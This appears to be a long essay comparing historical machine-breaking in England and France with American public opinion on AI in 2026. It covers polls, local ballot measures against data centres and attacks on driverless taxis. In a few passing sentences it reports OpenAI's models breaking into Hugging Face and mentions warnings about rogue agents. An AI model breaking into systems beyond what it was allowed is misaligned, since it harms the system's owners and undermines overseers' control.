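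Navickas's main source is the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a tenant farmer near Wakefield. In late March 1812 he noted a rumour that the Luddites would target threshing machines next. Many of his neighbours dismantled theirs. Tomlinson thought this "very impolitic", since it would put the idea into labourers' heads. He kept his own machine running, though he also loaded a gun and guarded his grain stacks until nearly one in the morning. Nobody came, but on 10 May somebody burned a threshing machine at Soothill, about six miles away. Navickas concludes that the Luddites achieved much of their aim through fear. The owners who took apart their own shearing frames that spring are further evidence for this.

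Adrian Randall, who studied the woollen districts, stresses that how workers received a machine depended on their community. Griffin gives the example of the scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning. In Yorkshire, journeymen in small workshops did scribbling as one of several tasks, and after some early trouble in the 1780s they accepted the engine, which left them their other work. In Wiltshire and Somerset, scribblers were men who did nothing else, and they fought the engine hard.

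Jones plays down the movement the most. He describes the Luddites as privileged craftsmen with local complaints, never more than a couple of thousand in an industry of a million workers, and says most raids involved four to ten men. He is probably right about the regular raiders, but others were involved too. Horn writes that thousands took part in the northern attacks, including many whose jobs no machine threatened, and a gang of ten can keep breaking frames for months only if the villagers keep quiet.

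### What the breakers won

The Luddites' first campaign, in the Midlands, destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 stocking frames, or 4 per cent. Horn finds that most specialists credit English machine-breakers with real but limited successes. Some historians have concluded that this kind of resistance had no chance of success, and Horn names David Landes and Joel Mokyr as the most influential of them.

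| Place and date | Main target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somerset, 1776 and 1781 | Spinning jennies | Little use of them until the late 1780s |
| Leicester, 1787 | Spinning machines | Mechanised spinning stayed away for a generation |
| Wiltshire, to 1802 | Gig mills and shearing frames | Gig mills did not return until after 1815 |
| Nottinghamshire, 1811–12 | Wide stocking frames | Better pay and an end to cut-ups, both short-lived |
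| Yorkshire, 1812 | Shearing frames | A brief halt |
| Southern England, 1830 | Threshing machines | Few in use in many districts until about 1840 |

The Luddites had the poorest results in the table. Large attacks did not always succeed either. In April 1826, Lancashire crowds broke about 1,000 power looms, worth £30,000, in 21 factories, but Horn does not count this as a victory.

It is hard to measure how much the West Country victories harmed the region's cloth trade. Workers kept the gig mill out of Wiltshire for more than a decade, while Yorkshire was taking over the county's trade. The woollen towns of Essex and East Anglia also lost most of their work to Yorkshire, where mills had more capital and more machines. Nobody has shown that Wiltshire would have kept its cloth industry if its workers had not resisted, and Yorkshire may have had other advantages. But keeping a machine out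 of one town does not stop other towns from using it and selling to the same customers.

### The French comparison

Horn thinks machine-breaking had more effect in France, and that historians of the Revolution mention it only in passing. French workers rarely broke machines before the late 1780s, but in the summer of 1789 they did so as part of the Revolution.

On 14 July 1789, as crowds in Paris stormed the Bastille, 200 to 300 woollen workers in Rouen forced their way past royal troops on the bridges over the Seine. Rouen was at the centre of France's attempt to industrialise on the English model, and the workers burned or broke English-style textile machines wherever they found them. At one factory, the firm's own workers drove the crowd back with weapons the owners had given them. By October, rioters in the region had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. Fewer than a third of the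 people arrested worked in textiles, and the most common occupation among them was farm labourer.

At Troyes, in Champagne, a crowd murdered the mayor on 9 September and mutilated his body. Placards had accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban put at least 800 people out of work. Over the following months several leading textile firms quietly dropped their plans to buy machines, and manufacturers moved into linen and high-quality hand-weaving.

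Horn also compares two inventors. After a mob destroyed James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767 and another crowd dismantled more of his machines in 1769, he moved to Nottinghamshire, even though it was notorious for frame-breaking. Horn attributes this to English owners being able to count on the state for protection. In France, Jacques Sauvade spent six years on costly experiments to develop a workshop for stamping out tableware and buckles at Saint-Étienne. Fork-makers surrounded it on 1 September 1789. He promised to hold back his improvements until people believed they would create jobs, and gave the mayor two vital cylinders for safekeeping. By morning the cylinders had vanished, and a crowd burned down the workshop. The soldiers arrived too late, perhaps on purpose. Sauvade received 1,500 livres in compensation and eventually moved his fork-making to the Vosges, where metalworkers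 accepted the machines. The trade flourished there but died out around Saint-Étienne.

Horn argues that this kind of fear held French industry back until about 1800, and he ends by noting that "'Ned Ludd' did not have a guillotine at his disposal." In a shorter essay, Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, he writes more bluntly that French crowds "largely got what they wanted" while English crowds sped up the change they were fighting.

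Horn acknowledges that other historians disagree. Charles Ballot, who wrote a history of the arrival of machines in French industry, did not think workers' hostility was a serious obstacle, and Frank Manuel and more recent scholars agree with him. The French economy had many other problems. English competition had grown after a trade treaty in 1786, war followed in 1792, and Horn himself blames smuggling, bad transport and shortages of raw materials for the failures after 1800. Part of his evidence is a petition from 1791 in which manufacturers at Troyes said they had stopped buying machines because rioters often attacked them. But they were asking the National Assembly for money, which gave them a good reason to blame rioters. The ban at Troyes is more convincing evidence, since it came the day after the murder and the city lost jobs because of it. Fear plainly stopped some owners from buying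 machines, but it is much less clear how much of the gap between the two countries it explains.

### Captain Swing

The last great English outbreak of machine-breaking came from farm labourers. Threshing, which meant beating grain loose with a flail, had provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh five times as much, and a water-powered one ten times as much. In August 1830 a gang in the Elham Valley in Kent warned farmers and then began destroying the machines. Magistrates who feared reprisals gave the first offenders four days in gaol, although the law allowed seven years' transportation, and labourers elsewhere took the sentence as permission. Unrest spread across the country, along with threatening letters signed "Swing". Later courts were harsher, with nineteen people hanged and about 500 transported to Australia.

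Hobsbawm and Rudé's classic 1969 history of the riots listed 1,475 incidents. Randall (2009) reports in *Captain Swing* that local historians have since found 3,283, and that the count of arson attacks has quadrupled. Randall warns that such lists can mislead because they put each incident under one heading, even though a crowd that set out to ask for higher wages might end the day smashing machines after being given beer.

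In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Caprettini and Voth used the longer list to study whether threshing machines caused the unrest. Nobody in 1830 kept a register of the machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them. Farms for sale often came with a machine, and manufacturers printed the names of their customers. They also included machines mentioned in official farming surveys. Across the 9,674 parishes in their data, the chance of a riot between 1830 and 1832 was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a known machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

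The difference could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or overstate it if something else about a parish brought both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a reason to own a machine that was unrelated to labourers' anger, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with more clay grew less wheat, bought fewer machines and had fewer riots. Before 1830, when machines were rarer, soil had no clear link with unrest.

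The method, which economists call an instrumental variable, divides one effect of the soil by the other. Going from no heavy soil to nothing but heavy soil lowers the expected number of riots in a parish by 0.218 and the number of recorded machines by 0.034, so

riots per machine ≈ 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4

That is far more than the 0.3 riots in the average parish, or the roughly 0.4 extra riots per machine that a direct comparison of parishes gives. The estimate cannot hold for every machine in the data, because about 600 machines at 6.4 riots each would have caused some 3,800 riots, more than the roughly 3,000 recorded in all the parishes.

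Machines missing from the newspaper advertisements probably explain much of this. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the advertisements included about one machine in nine everywhere, the soil's true effect on machines would be nine times larger, and the estimate would fall to about 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is rough, since parishes where rioters broke machines may not be typical. Machines would still be an important cause of the riots.

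A more basic objection is that wheat-growing areas might have been angrier for reasons other than machines, for example because farms hired many workers at harvest and had little work for them in winter. Caprettini and Voth reply that parishes with clay soil resembled the others in population, occupations and spending on the poor. They calculate in their working paper that the result would stay statistically significant unless about three quarters of soil's effect on riots came through something other than machines.

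Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from a manufacturing town as in parishes close to one. They explain that a labourer near a growing town could leave for a job there. This is reasonable, but the government also concentrated on putting down riots near towns, which may account for part of the difference. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

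*Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper by Voth and Caprettini, revised in 2019, also reported what happened after the riots. A parish at the average distance from the riots, about 32 kilometres, later bought 42 per cent more labour-saving farm machines than a parish that had rioted, and had a third more inventors with patents. This would be the best statistical evidence that machine-breaking slows technology down, but the published article leaves it out. The omission does not make the result wrong, but it means the result can't be cited as a finding of the published study.

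Older evidence supports the same conclusion about threshing machines, though not about patents. Hobsbawm and Rudé considered the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century and wrote that "the real name of King Ludd was Swing". Griffin agrees that farmers in many districts did without the machines for about a decade, partly because those who repaired or replaced them risked having their farms burned.

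The labourers also had an easier target than the croppers, because many farmers were not attached to their machines. Local ratepayers funded parish relief for unemployed labourers, so a farmer who saved money on threshing could lose it through the poor rate. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that threshing machines were hardly profitable. At Hindon in Wiltshire, farmers put their machines outside for the crowd to break. Many magistrates advised people to stop using the machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told them sharply that machines deserved the same legal protection as other property.

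### What decided the outcome

The availability of other work did much to settle these disputes. The first riots against spinning jennies in Lancashire, in 1768 and 1769, soon died down because the growing cotton trade had jobs for the people the machines displaced. The croppers had no similar trade to move into, and neither did farm labourers in Kent villages in winter.

Whether workers had a legal way to seek better terms also mattered. Nottingham's knitters supported a bill in the late 1770s to regulate their pay and apprenticeships. When it failed, they wrecked the house of Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against it, and about 300 of his frames. The rise in pay in March 1811 brought some weeks of quiet. In north-west Wiltshire in 1830, early increases in wages and poor relief seem to have moderated the riots. The magistrates who dealt with the Elham men gave them a light sentence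 but no change in conditions, which turned out to be the worst combination.

State force also affected the outcome. Soldiers saved Cartwright's mill, and Sauvade's was ruined because it had no soldiers to protect it. But repression mattered less than these cases suggest. The courts punished the Swing rioters more severely than the Luddites, and threshing machines still did not return, because too few farmers wanted them back badly enough.

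With so few cases, nobody can say how much each of these things mattered. The records are also lopsided, because newspapers reported burning mills but nobody recorded the farmers who were too nervous to buy a machine. People who want a lesson for AI can choose the precedent they prefer, citing Rawfolds to argue that resistance is futile or Kent to argue that it succeeds.

AI differs from the threshing machine in some clear ways, though. Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing machines took away the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties within a couple of decades, whereas more recent inventions displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually. AI may displace workers as quickly, but the jobs it threatens are not concentrated in one kind of village. AI is also harder to break, because a threshing machine stood in a barn that everyone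 in the parish could walk to, while a language model runs in data centres that may be in another country, and smashing an office computer does not damage the model.

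## What the public thinks of AI, and why

People who call AI's critics Luddites imply that the critics fear whatever is new or do not understand it. Surveys can test both explanations. If critics fear novelty, concern should fade as AI becomes familiar, and young people and regular users should worry least. If critics do not understand AI, people who know more about it should worry less. Critics who have thought the matter through should object to some uses of AI more than others, for reasons that fit their own circumstances.

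### Five years of concern

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans much the same question almost every year since 2021. Does the increased use of AI in daily life make them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited:

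| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost the whole rise came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so concern jumped in the months when many people were first trying a chatbot. A change of wording did not cause the jump, because Pew Research Center asked the same question in both surveys, though its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the wording was different in 2021.

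National concern has not fallen in the three years since its sudden jump, as it might have if people were only alarmed by something new. The national figure also combines opposite trends among older and younger adults. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has dropped from 59 to 47 per cent, as it would if a fear of novelty were fading. Among people under 30, who use AI most, it has risen from 42 to 55 per cent, and the share who are mainly excited has fallen from 25 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent.

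Concern about jobs may be part of the reason. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and only 5 per cent expected more jobs. Among people under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 81 per cent of Generation Z, adults born from 1997 onwards, expected fewer job opportunities.

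People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up nine points in a year, and 69 per cent were not. This is a little like the technology panics Orben describes, in which critics think other people are in danger. But both views can be right. If AI removed one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and so would most of the workers who thought their own job was safe.

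Opinion about the speed of AI progress has hardly changed in 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that in February 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent that it was advancing too slowly. In October, 64 per cent said it was advancing too quickly in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Between the two surveys, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Altman announced the singularity, but most people had apparently already made up their minds. No pollster has yet published comparable figures from after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

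### Use and knowledge

The public is now familiar with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In Pew's February survey, 49 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots, compared with 33 per cent in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. About a quarter said they used one every day.

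Users mostly think chatbots help them. Thirty per cent of adults said chatbots made them more productive, 5 per cent said less, and the rest noticed no difference or did not use them. Yet 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16 per cent expected a positive one. People were less pessimistic about the effect on their own lives, which 31 per cent expected to be negative and 23 per cent positive. A person can consistently hold all these views. For example, an illustrator might use an image generator to keep her clients and wish her competitors could not use one.

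Many people also expect both good and bad results from the same research. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent agreed that it would make life worse. About 70 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52 per cent expected valuable ones. These two figures total 122, so at least 22 per cent must have expected both.

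Regular users are more hopeful about AI than other people, which is the best evidence for the novelty explanation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American citizens in June and July. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, income and education. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once they controlled for use.

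Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. The trend over time is not enough to settle the question. Even if using AI caused the entire gap of about 20 points between users and everyone else, the 16-point rise in the share of users between Pew's two surveys would lower the national figure by only about three points, and bad news about jobs could easily cancel that out. This explanation fits young people less well, since they use AI more than their elders and have still become more worried each year since 2024.

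The ignorance explanation does worse. Quinnipiac asked people how much they knew about AI, and the ones who claimed to know most were the most likely to be very concerned:

| Say they know about AI | Very concerned | Very excited | Not excited at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 12% | 36% |
| A good amount | 39% | 7% | 24% |
| Just some | 35% | 4% | 28% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 3% | 54% |

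People often misjudge their own knowledge, and only about 200 people chose "a great deal". But if concern came mainly from ignorance, the trend in the first column would be reversed. Ignorance seems to go with a lack of enthusiasm instead, since more than half of the people who said they knew hardly anything were not excited at all. People who claimed to know the most were at both extremes, as people with a strong interest in a subject tend to be.

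*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a Future of Life Institute survey, found that 49 per cent of American adults expected somebody to develop AI as good as a human expert within two years, which suggests that worried people don't simply disbelieve the forecasts. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so there is some reason to be suspicious of its choice of questions, but it had little reason to inflate this figure. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), another survey, linked concern about AI to experience with chatbots, trust in science, a preference for precaution, and gender. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men were very concerned.

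### Americans and everybody else

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked its question. In South Korea, 16 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited in 2025, against 50 per cent in the United States. Novelty alone cannot explain the difference, because chatbots reached most countries at about the same time.

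International opinion of AI has also become more favourable. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites Stanford data in which the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. In Quinnipiac's polls of Americans, which asked a similar question about their own daily lives, the share fell from 38 per cent in April 2025 to 34 per cent in March 2026. The questions differ, so the size of the gap means little, but the trends go in opposite directions.

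Nobody has shown what causes the difference. People in fast-growing economies may associate new technology with rising incomes, and people elsewhere may have more trust in their governments to control it. Either explanation would mean that Americans' answers to polls about AI partly reflect their views of their own institutions.

### An experiment on trust

Surveys like these cannot separate AI from everything people associate with it. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tried to do so with an experiment. In March and April 2024, they randomly assigned members of the Understanding America Study, an internet panel that represents American adults, to read three short news extracts. One group of 744 people read about advances in AI, and another of 747 read about advances that did not involve AI. Both groups' extracts covered language, medicine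 and romantic relationships. After each extract, people rated how much they trusted the advance, from 1 to 5.

People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Researchers commonly treat a gap of 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

| Field | The AI extract | The other extract | Gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
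| Language | The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that finds cervical cancer in images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbots as romantic companions | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 |

The paired extracts differ in much more than whether they involve AI. Someone may trust a finding about brain chemistry and distrust a company that sells artificial girlfriends, without having any view of AI in general. The medical pair is the fairest comparison because both extracts describe a medical technology, and the gap there is small. The two larger gaps probably overstate how much people distrust AI itself.

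Nikolova and Angrisani also asked whether each extract made people afraid or excited, whether they understood it, and whether it could benefit humanity. They then estimated how much of the gap each answer accounted for. Fear accounted for only about 16 per cent of it in language, 7 per cent in medicine and 10 per cent in relationships. The main factor in medicine was that people found AI less exciting, and in relationships that they saw less benefit in it. These estimates are rough, because people who distrust something may then report being afraid of it, and random assignment does not rule this out.

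The gap in trust was no larger among people who had started out knowing little about AI or science, which is more evidence against the ignorance explanation. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* suggests that better communication about benefits and realistic expectations could build trust, and warns that distrust could lead to hasty regulation. The researchers' own results make it doubtful that better communication would work for products like the chatbot companions, because people who see little social benefit in a product may have understood it correctly.

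### What people who build AI think

Many people who work on AI also worry about its effects, which suggests that understanding AI doesn't remove the worry. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) with 212 members of the public. It found that 83 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of the practitioners thought AI was having a negative impact on society at present. For the longer term, 77 per cent of the public and 51 per cent of the practitioners expected a negative impact.

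Neither group is a representative sample. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through email lists at a British university, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people answer one another's surveys. They also asked participants to pass the survey on. Most participants were European, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996. About 30 per cent of the "public" group worked in technology. The 83 per cent is about twice the share of Americans who told Pew that they expected a negative effect on society, although Pew also let people answer that the good and bad would balance.

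The gap between the two groups is more informative than either figure, because Loakman and Lin recruited both in similar ways. In a larger American comparison from 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 members of the public and more than 1,000 people who had published work on AI, and also found the experts much more optimistic. But experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. People who like AI are more likely to choose a career in it, and the career pays well. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31 per cent of practitioners and 4 per cent of the public thought companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners' own interests may explain some of this difference.

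They conclude that the public needs to be better informed and that practitioners need to talk more to people outside the industry. Since about half of the practitioners expected AI to harm society overall, better information might make the public less negative about AI without making most people positive.

### The futures on offer

Surveys usually ask whether AI might go wrong, but in November 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that advises Democrats, asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about what AI companies would count as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 20 per cent found a world without work appealing and 65 per cent opposed it. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

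Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about science and technology policy, concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". If she is right, the usual reassurance from AI companies doesn't address their objection. A company that promises to solve the alignment problem and then automate nearly all work is still promising something they object to.

The same survey found that 58 per cent would push a button to stop AI from advancing. That figure probably overstates support for a halt, because a button allows only two answers. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll under the same title, offered four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that Americans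 want to slow AI development but not stop it.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized an earlier Blue Rose report as a Democratic messaging document, pointing out that its last slide showed which statements about AI did most to increase support for Democrats. ITIF, which used to give out the Luddite Award, isn't neutral either, but the objection is fair. One way to check for bias is to compare the firm's results with other pollsters'. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 per cent of people thought AI was moving too fast, which is lower than Pew's 63 per cent. The same poll found 44 per cent optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic about AI's future. These figures don't suggest that the firm exaggerated Americans' hostility to AI.

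The near tie in March also helps interpret the November results. People seem fairly evenly divided about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence", but seem to turn against it when a pollster describes a particular future without jobs or human rulers. Some may dislike losing work itself, and others may doubt that anyone would pay them. Another Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 people to imagine a world in which AI and robots did almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes that Americans want the gains from AI to be broadly and equally shared. The conclusion suits the politics of Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, but it also fits other evidence about who people trust.

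### The people in charge

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 per cent had none. Fifty-two per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own, although the poll came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and the release began by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. The poll also found that 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

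Party loyalty affects these answers. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 per cent. Confidence in AI companies also split by party. Nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats lacked it in 2024, but by 2026 the shares were 53 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats. Both parties were judging the same technology, so the new gap must come from how they see the people in charge of it.

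This is partly good sense and partly partisan loyalty. Whether a government will enforce rules on AI depends on who runs it, but the 20-point jump among Democrats seems too large to come only from careful thought about regulatory policy.

People also judge AI very differently depending on its use. The Annenberg researchers asked about 13 areas of life and subtracted the share who expected AI to do harm from the share who expected it to do good. Medical research was the only area with a positive result, at 41 points. Education was at minus 11, jobs at minus 46, children's safety online at minus 50, and privacy and data security at minus 63. When Quinnipiac asked people in March to imagine an AI tool that was provably better than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent wanted a human and the AI together, 3 per cent wanted only the AI, and 14 per cent wanted only the human, as someone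 who feared every use of AI would.

The public is similarly selective about work. A poll for the magazine The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. The magazine's staff noted that these two are already the most exposed to AI, and they suspect that people treat a danger as theoretical until they see its effects. If so, opposition could grow quickly as AI spreads to other trades, and current polls would be a poor guide to later ones.

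### Data centres

Data centres have become the main target of organised opposition to AI, since they have an obvious location and language models do not. Gallup first asked about them in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 per cent since Gallup first asked about them in 2001.

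Opposition then grew. The Annenberg researchers found that 49 per cent of people opposed new local data centres in February and March, and 61 per cent did in June and July. Their spring figure is far lower than Gallup's because they let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea. Among those with an opinion, about 70 per cent were opposed in the spring, close to Gallup's 72 per cent, and about 81 per cent in the summer. By mid-August, a poll of registered voters for Heatmap Pro put opposition at 75 per cent and strong support at 4 per cent, down from 13 per cent a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

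Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points over four months, but Annenberg found no significant change over that period in what people expected AI to do to the country. If dislike of AI had been driving the rise, those expectations should have worsened too. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about the technology than light users, but just as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60 per cent of each group). The finding about heavy users is less certain, because Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found more support for data centres among people who use AI.

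Opponents of data centres give mostly local reasons. When Gallup asked them an open question about why, half mentioned the centres' use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution and noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land and other local effects, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself. Gallup's question is better evidence than Quinnipiac's, which gave people a list of three reasons that left out AI. Quinnipiac's figures look even more local, with 72 per cent of opponents citing electricity costs, 64 per cent water and 41 per cent noise.

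Local drawbacks may not fully explain opposition to data centres. Among people who told Gallup they were not worried about the environment, 52 per cent opposed a data centre. A nuclear plant is also large, uses a lot of water and carries the risk of an accident, yet people like it better. This may be because a nuclear plant supplies electricity to the people around it, while a data centre uses their electricity to serve customers everywhere.

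### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Bloomberg's count, relayed in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), a single town voted in favour. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and the speed of AI building.

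More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Five places there, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans. Four others, including Defiance and Conneaut, banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Lancashire rioters applied a similar rule when they spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer. The Ohio limits keep out data centres on a scale that suits a distant owner rather than the town.

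These towns are not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when somebody nearby has proposed a data centre and somebody else has organised against it. Some of the questions, including several in Illinois, were only advisory. Still, 40 of the 41 results went the same way, and opposition extends beyond the towns that voted. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

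Democratic-led New York and Republican-led Texas both paused permits for large data centres in 2026, according to the Annenberg researchers. President Trump has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, but in Annenberg's summer survey 54 per cent of Republicans opposed new centres in their area, as did 69 per cent of Democrats.

Axios reports that companies cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, and that Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint". Local opposition is therefore one of the few things outside the industry that may already be slowing AI. Developers can still build elsewhere, as mill owners did when Wiltshire's shearmen kept out the gig mill, but that is harder when forty towns and two large states object in the same year.

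### Boos, traffic cones and fires

In May 2026 Gloria Caulfield, a property executive in Florida, told graduating students that "artificial intelligence is the next Industrial Revolution". The crowd booed, and the video spread widely. Caulfield presumably meant to encourage them, but someone about to look for a first job has more reason to think of the hand-loom weavers it put out of work. Axios reported the episode alongside a Gallup finding that only 18 per cent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. One audience's reaction is weak evidence, but it is consistent with that figure and with Pew's results for people under 30.

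Physical attacks on AI have been rare, and most have involved driverless taxis, which anyone in the street can reach. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled the taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which confused the sensors but did no damage. Knitters in Arnold did much the same in 1811, when they disabled stocking frames by removing the jack-wires. The San Francisco activists had a clear complaint about the cars they disabled, which was that companies were testing them on public streets without residents' consent.

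Later attacks are harder to interpret. A crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a driverless taxi in February 2024, and protesters burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during demonstrations against immigration raids. The Luddites sent employers letters with demands, but nobody in either crowd seems to have asked the taxi company for anything. The Los Angeles protesters may have burned the taxis simply because they were convenient targets.

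In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI, though the group had already broken with him.

Such incidents involve very few people, whereas majorities in dozens of towns have voted for restrictions. The New Luddites who marched in New York during the Summer of Ludd stamped on a cardboard phone. Few of Nottingham's knitters could vote, and they petitioned Parliament before they began smashing machines. Residents of Piqua who wanted to keep out a data centre could do so by voting.

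## Whether the labels change what people think and do

Anyone in Piqua who followed the news before the vote could have heard Altman say that the singularity had arrived and Friedberg call the fear of losing jobs "a Luddite idea". Those words may have made no difference, persuaded some voters, or annoyed others into supporting the ban. The election result is consistent with all three.

Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers randomly assign people to read different words and then compare their answers. They can test several ways a label itself might affect people. Hearing that a technology is inevitable might make people give up or resist harder. Companies that believe they are in a race might begin competing because of that belief. An insult might shame doubters into silence unless they adopt it for themselves, and talk of danger might make a product seem more powerful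 than it is.

### How far wording moves opinion

Reading a single sentence about AI does very little to change support for developing it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a sentence about AI solving the world's problems and others a sentence about AI bringing dangers that could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent among those who read the frightening one and 58 per cent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

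Reading a whole article changes opinion more than a label does. In May 2024 researchers showed one group of Americans a mock news story of about 400 words on how AI would improve health, work, public safety and schools. A second group read a matching story about the risks, and a third read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the story about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the story about benefits raised it by 0.24. The story about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the story about benefits did not reduce it.

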